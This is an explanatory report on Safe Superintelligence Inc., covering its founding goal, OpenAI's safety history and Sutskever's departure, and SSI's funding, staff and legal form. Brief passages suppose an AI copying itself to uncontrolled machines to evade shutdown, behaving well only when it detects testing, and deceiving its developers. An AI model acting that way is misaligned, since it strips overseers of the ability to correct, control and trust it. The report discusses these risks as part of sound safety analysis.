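# Safe superintelligence as a company goal: what dedicated labs do differently, and whether it can work

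## What does it mean to make safe superintelligence a company's only goal?

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced it on 19 June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, as Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune. Its only declared purpose is to build a safe AI system that is far more capable than any person.

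SSI is the clearest example of a dedicated lab, a company whose only stated goal is to build safe superintelligence. Most of its competitors are general AI developers, which build advanced AI and sell products based on it, with safety as one of several aims. The broader term "safety-first lab" covers any developer founded mainly out of concern about AI risk, whether or not it sells anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is both a safety-first lab and a general AI developer.

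In this report, superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers use the term more loosely. The Associated Press's *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company* defines it as AI that is smarter than humans, while Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* adds that such a system would improve itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard. In a July 2023 interview, transcribed in the forum post *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, Sutskever likened an AGI to a person or a co-worker and said a superintelligence is far more capable than that. OpenAI's president suggested in September 2026 that AGI had more or less arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra, but outside evaluators disagreed, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

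Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is checking, which is much of the difficulty. Developers can correct misbehaviour they catch in testing, but Singh points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing cannot prove that no serious problem remains. Testing is even less reliable when a system is cleverer than its testers, since it might behave well only because it has worked out that it is being tested.

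Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024) describes Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling, the idea that AI improves with vastly more compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Compute is expensive, and general AI developers pay for part of it by selling access to their existing models. A dedicated lab forgoes that income and needs investors instead. SSI's investors include the chipmaker Nvidia, and SSI says Nvidia's money will let it increase its compute tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

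A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so models soon lose the label. In November 2026, frontier models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which Zvi's *AI #195* lists among that month's new models. SSI has not published a model. Nobody outside the company and its confidants can say whether it is at the frontier, well behind it, or, as its investors presumably hope, taking a route that makes the comparison irrelevant.

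### The founding statement

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) describes itself publicly mainly in a text of little more than 200 words on its website. In it the founders commit themselves to "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They call SSI the world's first "straight-shot" lab of this kind, meaning that it plans to work directly towards superintelligence without releasing products on the way. The usual alternative is iterative deployment, in which a developer releases successively stronger models so that it and society can learn from each one.

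The founders also say they treat safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve "in tandem", and they plan to raise capabilities as fast as possible while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". They do not promise the slow, cautious company that SSI's name might suggest. Their plan is to maximise speed with safety as a constraint, which is useful only if somebody can measure safety and capabilities and compare them. The founders give no measure of either, which matters for the later question of what an outsider could check.

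"Ahead" also has to mean something weaker than a first reading of the statement suggests. Three months after the launch, Sutskever told Reuters that SSI had identified a new mountain to climb, that everything people know about AI would change at the summit, and that "the most important superintelligence safety work" would take place at that point. If so, the hard problems will remain unsolved until then, and safety can only be ahead of what the system can do at each moment. That position is coherent, and arguably the only one open to a company that expects its own methods to be overturned.

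The last element is money. The founders write that their business model leaves safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", and that a single focus spares them the distraction of management overhead and product cycles. Sutskever told Bloomberg at the launch, in remarks that GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reproduces, that the company would avoid having to run a large product and being stuck in a "competitive rat race". A company without customers has no quarterly sales to protect, but it still has shareholders who expect a return. The founders say SSI's investors share the goal, though for now we have only their word for it.

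### "Safe like nuclear safety"

The statement doesn't define "safe". Sutskever gave a rough definition in the Bloomberg interview: "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". "Trust and safety" is what internet companies typically call their content moderation teams, according to GZERO Media.

Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a chatbot writes racist abuse when a user asks for it. This trust-and-safety failure does harm, possibly to many people, but the developer can find out, patch the model and carry on. The second case involves the system Sutskever told Bloomberg he had in mind, a giant data centre "autonomously developing technology" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence*). The staff notice that it is working towards something they never asked for and try to shut it down, but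 it has already copied itself to machines they don't control, and there may be nobody who can patch it.

Sutskever had already used the nuclear comparison in the July 2023 interview, while he was still at OpenAI. He said that whoever builds a reactor must make sure it won't melt down even in an earthquake, or if somebody smashes a truck into it. By that standard, a safe system must behave well under conditions its operator did not choose, including hostile ones. That standard also explains the preference, which AIwire (2024) drew from the Bloomberg interview, for engineering safety into the AI system itself rather than adding guardrails after development. A guardrail such as a filter on a chatbot's answers would do little against the data centre in the example, which does its damage by acting.

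The comparison with nuclear safety conveys how bad a failure could be and how early the builder must deal with the risk, but it doesn't provide a method for preventing failure. Nuclear engineers know the physics of a meltdown in detail and can calculate margins against it, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would fail. A reactor also has no goals and doesn't try to get around its containment, as a superintelligence might.

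The reactor comparison also covers only alignment, the first of three challenges that Sutskever listed in 2023. The second was that the people who control a superintelligence would have interests of their own. They could misuse even an aligned system, just as a reactor that never melts down can still supply a weapons programme. The third, which he called natural selection, was that ideas and organisations keep changing, so even a good arrangement may not last.

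When SSI launched, Sutskever said that safe superintelligence should, at minimum, "not harm humanity at a large scale", in a passage quoted by Slashdot. Beyond that, he would like it to be a force for good, based on values such as liberty and democracy. His minimum concerns outcomes, whereas alignment concerns whether a system matches its developers' intentions. A Slashdot commenter imagined North Korea stealing the finished model and replacing its values with the regime's own. The altered model might be perfectly aligned with its new owners and still fail Sutskever's minimum if they used it for large-scale harm. "Safe" in SSI's sense therefore has to include keeping the model from people who would misuse it, which is perhaps why the founders list security beside safety in their statement.

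GZERO Media objected from the other side, asking whether a system is still safe if it perpetuates racial bias, makes up answers or deceives its users. The objection is fairly easy to answer for bias and made-up answers, since Sutskever was ranking dangers and did not deny the smaller ones. Deception is harder to treat as a smaller danger. A trust-and-safety team can deal with a model that misleads a customer about a refund, but if the same model misleads its developers about what it is doing, the alignment failure stays hidden until it is too late to correct. A lab that ignored the deception of customers would lose a chance to practice dealing with the deception of developers.

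Reuters asked Sutskever in September 2024 how SSI would decide what counts as safe. He answered that this needed significant research and that he did not want to claim "definitive answers just yet". The public wording has not become much more precise since. Nvidia invested in July 2026 after seeing some of SSI's unpublished research, and its press release described the aim as "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). That is an investor's description, and it doesn't explain what "robustly" means.

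### A test for a dedicated lab

Plenty of companies say that they want to build very powerful AI safely. A dedicated lab should meet four narrower conditions:

1. Safe superintelligence is its sole goal. It declares no other line of work.
2. It releases no products before the superintelligence.
3. It does not depend on sales, its own or a parent company's, to keep going.
4. Safety is a condition of success. By the lab's own account, a superintelligence that turned out unsafe would be a failure and not a partial achievement.

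The second and third conditions are distinct in practice, because a research division that sells nothing itself can still face commercial pressure through its budget if it depends entirely on its parent's revenue. Outsiders can observe much about a company's products and sales, but they rely mostly on what the company says about its goal and its standard of success.

The table applies the test to SSI and four other organisations. Google DeepMind is the AI research arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design.

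| | Sole goal | No earlier products | No dependence on sales | Safety a condition of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Yes, as stated | Yes, so far | Yes; investors pay | Yes, as stated |
| OpenAI | No | No; sells GPT models | No | In part |
| Anthropic | No | No; sells Claude models | No | In part |
| Google DeepMind | No | No; Google sells Gemini models | No; relies on Alphabet | In part |
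| LawZero | No; safe AI, but not superintelligence as such | Yes, as far as is known | Yes; donors pay | Yes, as stated |

Only SSI meets all four conditions, though for two of them we have only its own word. Its pass on the second condition, having no earlier products, is also less secure than it looks. Sutskever has said repeatedly that the first product will be the safe superintelligence. Yet when Reuters asked whether he would release an AI as smart as humans before that, he did not rule it out, saying that a definitive plan was difficult to offer and that the decision "may not just be up to" SSI. In August 2026 an investor, Gavin Baker of the Atreides fund, said that SSI intended to launch a first language model within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. The newspaper also reported an unsourced estimate that some investors were pressing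 for progress towards a product, and a rumour that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model in secret. SSI confirmed none of this, and no launch appears to have followed. If SSI did release such a model, it would no longer meet the second condition, and investor pressure for a product would make its independence from sales less meaningful.

The "in part" entries are there because a company can easily claim to meet the fourth condition, and such a claim is hard to reject outright. All three general AI developers say their work requires safety, and they sometimes give up products for it. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, Live Science reports, but it had other models to sell. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting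 security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework (a developer's published rules linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards). A general AI developer with an unsafe model loses or restricts one product, whereas SSI, if it keeps to its plan, has no other product to fall back on. Safety therefore matters more to SSI, but SSI also has more to lose by admitting that its only system isn't safe.

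Having no product is not unusual. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 "neolabs", independent research companies that had appeared over two years and together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial. Many of these labs would meet the second condition, at least for a while, without any particular commitment to safety.

The word "superintelligence" is no longer very informative either. Meta, which depends on advertising, named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team the same year. Neither company has made safety its sole aim, but their leaders can sound much like the founders of a dedicated lab. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry to put safety, alignment and security first, as Common Dreams reported. At the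 end of that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI labs to agree on limits to how smart a superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). On paper, that is more restraint than SSI's founders have offered, since they promise speed in their statement and don't mention a limit.

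## Why did the founders want a separate company?

SSI is the second organisation Sutskever has helped to found to develop advanced AI safely. The first, OpenAI, began in 2015 as a non-profit with Elon Musk as its main funder, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that he and the other founders did not want any one person to control AGI (Gold and Delouya, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026). Sutskever stayed at OpenAI for almost a decade, long enough to see how its safeguards worked in practice.

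### The promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also made an unusual promise, known as the assist clause, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The aim was to avoid a race late in AGI development that left no time for safety precautions. A lab one month ahead of its rival would lose its lead if it spent three extra months on testing, but not if the rival had joined it.

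The clause depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI would decide which projects were value-aligned and how close they were, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The same charter said OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, and a company that believes it leads the field will seldom conclude that another is about to win. OpenAI also expected to need substantial resources, so it needed investors. It capped their returns, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was meant to remove the incentive to chase unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

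Microsoft, an investor, may have weakened the clause early on. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, had put keeping the clause first on a list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal was closing, he found a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled in a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman says he doesn't remember the confrontation that followed. Amodei's percentage may be high, since OpenAI could still have helped a rival without merging, but a merger, the strongest form of assistance, would have needed Microsoft's consent.

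OpenAI has since dropped the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported in April. By then SSI had spent nearly two years describing itself as the kind of project the promise covered, though it had shown outsiders no evidence that it was close to success. OpenAI also changed its mission statement. Willison (2026) compared the yearly versions in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and found that the 2024 text was a single sentence that didn't mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the loss of the word "safely" to the company's restructuring as a for-profit. A missing word is weak evidence of what a company does, and how it treats its safety researchers is better evidence.

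### Superalignment and the missing compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI launched the Superalignment team, led jointly by Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that this was difficult because existing methods relied on people to judge an AI system's behaviour, and people would not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves.

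They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as capable as a human researcher, and then use vast amounts of compute to multiply its work. To trust such a system, they needed other AI systems to help people evaluate its answers, and automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the model. They would also train misaligned models on purpose to check that their methods caught them. They would consider the problem solved only if their evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

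Almost every step of this plan needed a lot of compute, so OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. This amount was fixed, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI used more compute. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. The team would get 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company used 500 units in the fourth year, the team's share that year would be 1 per cent.

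OpenAI never gave the team even the 20% of its computing power that it had promised, according to half a dozen unnamed sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The team got a far smaller allocation from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, the leadership routinely refused. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of chips had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

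The same source said that the team never learned how to calculate the 20 per cent, and that OpenAI could have meant to deliver most of it in the fourth year. If so, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise by May 2024, when three years remained. But a company that plans to provide most of the compute later has little reason to refuse small requests now, and OpenAI then closed the team that was supposed to receive it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

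Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. His posts matter because he put his name to them. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs or their shares, at a time when OpenAI's exit agreements threatened people who criticised the company with the loss of vested equity. (Altman said he had not known about that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.)

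OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had been the main group researching systems that did not exist yet, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that they wanted rigorous testing of the models under development and a tight feedback loop. That is a defensible research strategy, and it is also the kind of safety work a company needs to do to ship its next product.

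### The board fires Altman, then takes him back

The non-profit's board had the formal power to put safety first, since it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Many people assumed the cause was a dispute about safety. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that Sutskever and Altman had clashed over how fast to commercialise AI and what to do about its potential harms.

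The decision to fire Altman was reversed within five days. Brockman resigned, Microsoft moved to hire Altman, and hundreds of employees threatened to quit, as Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) recounts. On 20 November Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing and threatened to leave unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, 2023). Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never went back to work at OpenAI. Kahn's sources say he played no further part in running Superalignment.

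### What Sutskever said under oath

Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission, and Sutskever was deposed in the case in October 2025. In the testimony, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He had considered it for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

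These are complaints about honesty and management. Safety came up in one episode in the memo, in which Altman allegedly misled Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, about whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever admitted that he had heard this only from Murati, who supplied most of the memo's evidence, and had not checked it with the colleague whose opinion was in question. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

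The trial in spring 2026 filled part of that gap. According to Harrison Dupré, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. This appears to be the same episode, described by the person who took part in it. Altman denied being dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Fortune (2026).

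Sutskever testified on 11 May that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). He called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary", because he had felt that the company would otherwise be destroyed. He also weakened Musk's case by saying that he had never promised OpenAI would stay a non-profit and that its mission was "larger than its nonprofit or for-profit structure" (Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*). That view fits his next step, SSI, which is a company with investors.

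The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). The verdict is little evidence of whether OpenAI neglected safety, because the judge had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (AP).

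The deposition contains Sutskever's only direct answer about why he left. He said that he had "a big new vision, and it felt more suitable for a new company", and that SSI's purpose was "to do a new and different kind of research". He didn't mention compute, products or Altman. In his farewell post, which Hetzner reproduced, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Neither statement is strong evidence that he was content, because departing staff had reasons to be polite and Sutskever still holds OpenAI shares that he valued at about $7 billion in May 2026. But the claim that he left because OpenAI gave his safety team too few resources is an inference.

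### The case for starting again

The argument for a separate company is roughly that safety researchers and product teams compete for the same chips. Using chips to serve paying customers earns money this quarter, which buys more chips, while using them for alignment experiments earns nothing. If an experiment concerns systems that don't exist yet, a manager can also postpone it for three months without visible harm. The same reasoning applies at the next budget, so the safety team can lose every time even if nobody is hostile to safety. The remedy is a company without products, which is what SSI's founders set out to build.

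OpenAI's history supports this argument. Kahn's sources describe the quarterly budgets and refused requests we would expect if it were right, and Leike explicitly blamed products. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for AGI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products while she was there. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she left after OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024. (It also reports that Campbell heard then that Superalignment would close, but Kahn's account from May 2024 is earlier and more detailed.) Hetzner quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever, as saying that people interested in safety wanted significant resources for it and people interested in profits didn't.

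Kahn's sources do not say, however, who got the chips that Superalignment was refused. A lab without customers would avoid the problem if the chips went to serving ChatGPT's customers, but not if they went to training the next, more capable model. SSI plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible, so its safety and capability experiments will compete for the same machines. OpenAI at least named a percentage of compute for safety, while SSI's founders commit no share in their statement.

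Personal conflict also explains part of what happened. Five of Kahn's sources said that access to compute got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost the only leader with enough standing to argue for its budget. A sixth said that the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, and all the sources agreed that the team never came near 20 per cent. I think commercial pressure mattered more than the feud, but I have low confidence in that ranking.

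One episode from the crisis fits badly with a pure safety motive. On the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a safety-conscious rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, and that he "really did not want" it. When the lawyer asked why, he said he just didn't want to. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

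The board was also badly equipped for what it tried to do. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He also misjudged the employees, expecting them not to feel strongly either way, although he had worked with them for years. The Mendocino Voice reports that Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the board doubted what its chief executive was telling it. A company with no products can have the same problem. If anything, its directors know less, because they have no customers or outside users to tell them how the system behaves.

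Of these problems, investors' power is the hardest to escape by starting a new company. Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft had pushed for Altman's return and a new board. Microsoft could do this without a vote because it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs in a new subsidiary, which would have left the directors in charge of a company with few employees. SSI has no revenue from products, so it depends on its investors more than OpenAI did, and its researchers can also leave for a richer employer. A founder who keeps firm control could resist that pressure better than OpenAI's board did, but safety would then depend on the founder's judgement, and OpenAI's founders had set out to keep AGI out of any one person's hands. Sutskever seems aware of this risk. He said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that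 choosing between the candidates will be like "choosing between different politicians".

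## How is Safe Superintelligence Inc. organised and funded?

Sutskever is SSI's chief executive and leads its research. He is the main reason investors have put money into the company, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. SSI's small staff works in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The company had 10 employees in September 2024, according to a Reuters report reprinted in WebJosh's *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever's New Safety-Focused AI Startup SSI Raises $1 billion*. It had about 20 in early 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than 1,000, and just over 50 by August 2026, according to Globes.

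### A small and secretive staff

SSI is small by choice. Dina reports that when Nvidia invested, Levy wrote that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer" ("cracked" is slang for extremely skilled). A company on that model spends mostly on compute and very little on managers, salespeople or customer support. In early 2025, investors valued SSI at $30 billion, or about $1.5 billion per employee.

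In 2024, Gross said SSI spent hours checking whether job candidates had "good character" and cared more about extraordinary ability than credentials (Reuters, in Business Day, 2024). He also wanted people who were interested in the work but "not interested in the scene, in the hype" (CDO Magazine).

SSI's secrecy rules are known only from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. The company discourages employees from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles. Candidates must put their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks mobile and Wi-Fi signals, before an in-person interview. Such rules make sense for a company whose main asset is an idea that a richer competitor could copy, and they would also help protect a dangerous model from theft.

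Investors, too, had received only limited insight into SSI's research by April 2025, according to the Financial Times report behind The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. They were therefore betting largely on Sutskever's record. James Cham of the venture firm Bloomberg Beta, which had not invested, told the Journal that SSI was "super-high risk".

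### Meta's offer and Gross's departure

The founders originally split the work, Verdict reported, with Sutskever as chief scientist, Levy as principal scientist and Gross handling compute and fundraising. Gross was also chief executive, and the arrangement lasted about a year.

Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025. Sutskever rejected both the bid and Meta's attempt to hire him, according to unnamed sources in a CNBC report carried by OODA Loop. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then sought to hire Gross and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub and Gross's partner in an investment fund. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had hired both by 30 June.

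SSI confirmed the departure but not the bid. In a message to staff and investors, posted in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever wrote that Gross had left on 29 June. He said that he was now "formally" chief executive, that Levy was president, and that the technical team would continue to report to him. He acknowledged rumours that companies wanted to buy SSI, without naming any, and said that he and his colleagues were "focused on seeing our work through". Research seems to have changed little, but SSI lost the founder who raised the money and arranged the compute, and it hasn't said who took over those jobs.

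Sutskever's refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about independence, since Meta could have offered far more compute than SSI had. It is weaker evidence of what the company's other shareholders wanted. Sutskever was already very rich from his OpenAI shares, so he could afford to turn down a price that a venture fund would have liked to take. Nobody has reported what Meta offered.

Gross and Friedman's fund, NFDG, invested in SSI in September 2024, so Gross was on both sides of that deal. *Meta tried to buy Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, now hiring its CEO* (Hemmadi, 2025) cites sources who said that Meta was in talks to buy out the fund in June 2025. Globes, in *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer* (2025), instead expected Meta to take a stake in the fund, and added that the future of the fund's portfolio was unclear. If Meta did acquire part of NFDG's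 holdings, it may own a small stake in SSI, which had refused its acquisition offer.

### How much money has SSI raised?

SSI has raised money in three known steps since its launch.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Named investors | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel | SSI announced the amount; unnamed sources gave the valuation |
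| April 2025 | $2 billion | About $32 billion | Greenoaks, Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet, Nvidia | Press reports |
| 27 July 2026 | Undisclosed; reports range from "multiple billions" to $5 billion | Undisclosed | Nvidia | Both companies announced the deal; the amounts come from unnamed sources or none |

SSI's valuation rose while it was negotiating its 2025 funding round. On 7 February the talks were at $20 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*. Eleven days later Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, relayed a Bloomberg report of more than $30 billion, with $500 million coming from the venture firm Greenoaks. The Wall Street Journal then reported $30 billion and the Financial Times $32 billion. Both figures may be right, because investors quote a company's value either before or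 after adding the new investment, and $30 billion plus the new $2 billion makes $32 billion.

NVIDIA (2026) called its investment "substantial" in the press release but gave no figure. One person familiar with the deal told The Information that it was several billion dollars, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Globes and an article by 余 (2026) for the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, both give a figure of $5 billion, but neither names a source for it.

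If Nvidia did invest $5 billion, the three rounds add up to $8 billion. But Globes gives a total of $7 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites the data firm PitchBook's figure of "more than $7 billion". The simplest explanation is that Nvidia invested about $4 billion, which would still count as several billion. Another is that someone left out the first round, as happened in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, which puts SSI's fundraising before the deal at about $2 billion, while The Information's figure is more than $3 billion. SSI also raised an unknown amount of seed money before September 2024, which makes the gap slightly wider. The total of a little over $3 billion before Nvidia's investment is fairly solid, while a total of $7 billion to $8 billion afterwards is plausible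 but unconfirmed.

SSI's $32 billion valuation, which journalists still cited in the summer of 2026, is also out of date because it was set in April 2025. Nvidia and SSI have not published the price of the new shares, so outsiders can't work out how much of the company Nvidia owns.

### From Google's chips to Nvidia's

SSI had not chosen a chip supplier when it raised its first billion dollars. By April 2025 it relied mainly on tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs and rents out through its cloud business. Most of the industry uses Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also bought shares in SSI, according to the single source in Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Alphabet thus supplied and partly owned SSI while its Google DeepMind division competed with SSI.

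The agreement of July 2026 gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system for data centres, which reached full production that month. SSI plans to increase its compute tenfold, but neither company has disclosed the starting point, so outsiders can't work out how many chips that means. The companies also didn't explain in the announcement whether SSI will buy the machines, rent them or receive them as part of the investment. Alphabet is still a shareholder as far as is known, which would make SSI one of the few companies backed by both Nvidia and Alphabet, which are rival chip suppliers, as Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) points out.

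SSI said it was expanding because "our research is worth scaling". A year earlier, after Gross left, Sutskever had assured his staff and investors that "we have the compute". The two statements are consistent if SSI spent its first two years on experiments too small to need a very large computer and now wants to test whether the results hold in larger models.

Nvidia gets several things besides shares, most obviously a customer. According to Globes, SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nvidia invests $5 billion and SSI spends $4 billion of it on Nvidia systems that cost $2 billion to make. Nvidia makes a $2 billion profit on the sale, so its $5 billion of shares cost it a net $3 billion. It can therefore afford a higher price per share than an investor who sells nothing to SSI. This also means that the price Nvidia paid,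 if it ever becomes public, will be poorer evidence of what SSI is worth than a price set by an ordinary fund.

Nvidia also won a well-known lab from Google when Google's chips had become a serious alternative to its own. 余 sees the deal as part of a pattern in which Nvidia ties promising labs to its hardware with capital and compute. As an earlier case, 余 cites Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati started after leaving OpenAI. SSI will also help Nvidia develop its current and future computing platforms. If Sutskever's research leads to a different kind of AI, Nvidia will learn early what sort of chips that AI needs.

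Nvidia saw SSI's unpublished research before it invested. The companies don't mention in their press release whether this access continues. SiliconANGLE adds that Nvidia credited SSI with significant research milestones, but the release contains no such claim. Nvidia's decision to invest billions after seeing the work is the best outside evidence so far that the research is promising, because Nvidia has the technical expertise to judge it. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to like any research that needs a lot of chips, and there is no sign that it assessed whether the resulting system would be safe.

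### Legal form and control

Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. This could matter to a dedicated lab if, for example, a competitor offered twice the market price for SSI and the directors believed the competitor would be careless with the technology. The directors of a public benefit corporation could cite its purpose when they refused. Directors of an ordinary corporation would still have considerable freedom to refuse, but they would have more to fear from shareholders who wanted the money.

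SSI is probably an ordinary corporation. Reuters reported in 2024 that it had "a regular for-profit structure", unlike OpenAI's. SSI applied for three trademarks on 15 May 2025. Gleanmark's *Safe Superintelligence Inc* lists the owner as "Corp.", and TrademarkDir's *SAFE SUPERINTELLIGENCE* gives the owner's entity code as 03, which presumably means the same. The available filings are consistent with the Reuters report but can't prove it, because a public benefit corporation is also a corporation and could well be listed the same way.

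SSI's charter, which it must file with the state where it incorporates, would show whether it is a public benefit corporation. Brief searches turned up no charter, no California registration and no Form D, the notice that many private companies send to the American securities regulator when they sell shares. These documents may exist, but SSI hasn't published them. Neither its website nor the Nvidia announcement calls it a public benefit corporation. That is weak evidence that it isn't one, because companies that take on the extra duty usually want people to know. For example, UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google's former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion* describes Discovery Loop, the lab that Jeff Dean set up in 2026, as a public benefit corporation. Startupim's *Safe Superintelligence*, an entry in an Israeli start-up directory, lists a company registration number for SSI, which suggests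 that it has a local subsidiary but gives no information about the parent company.

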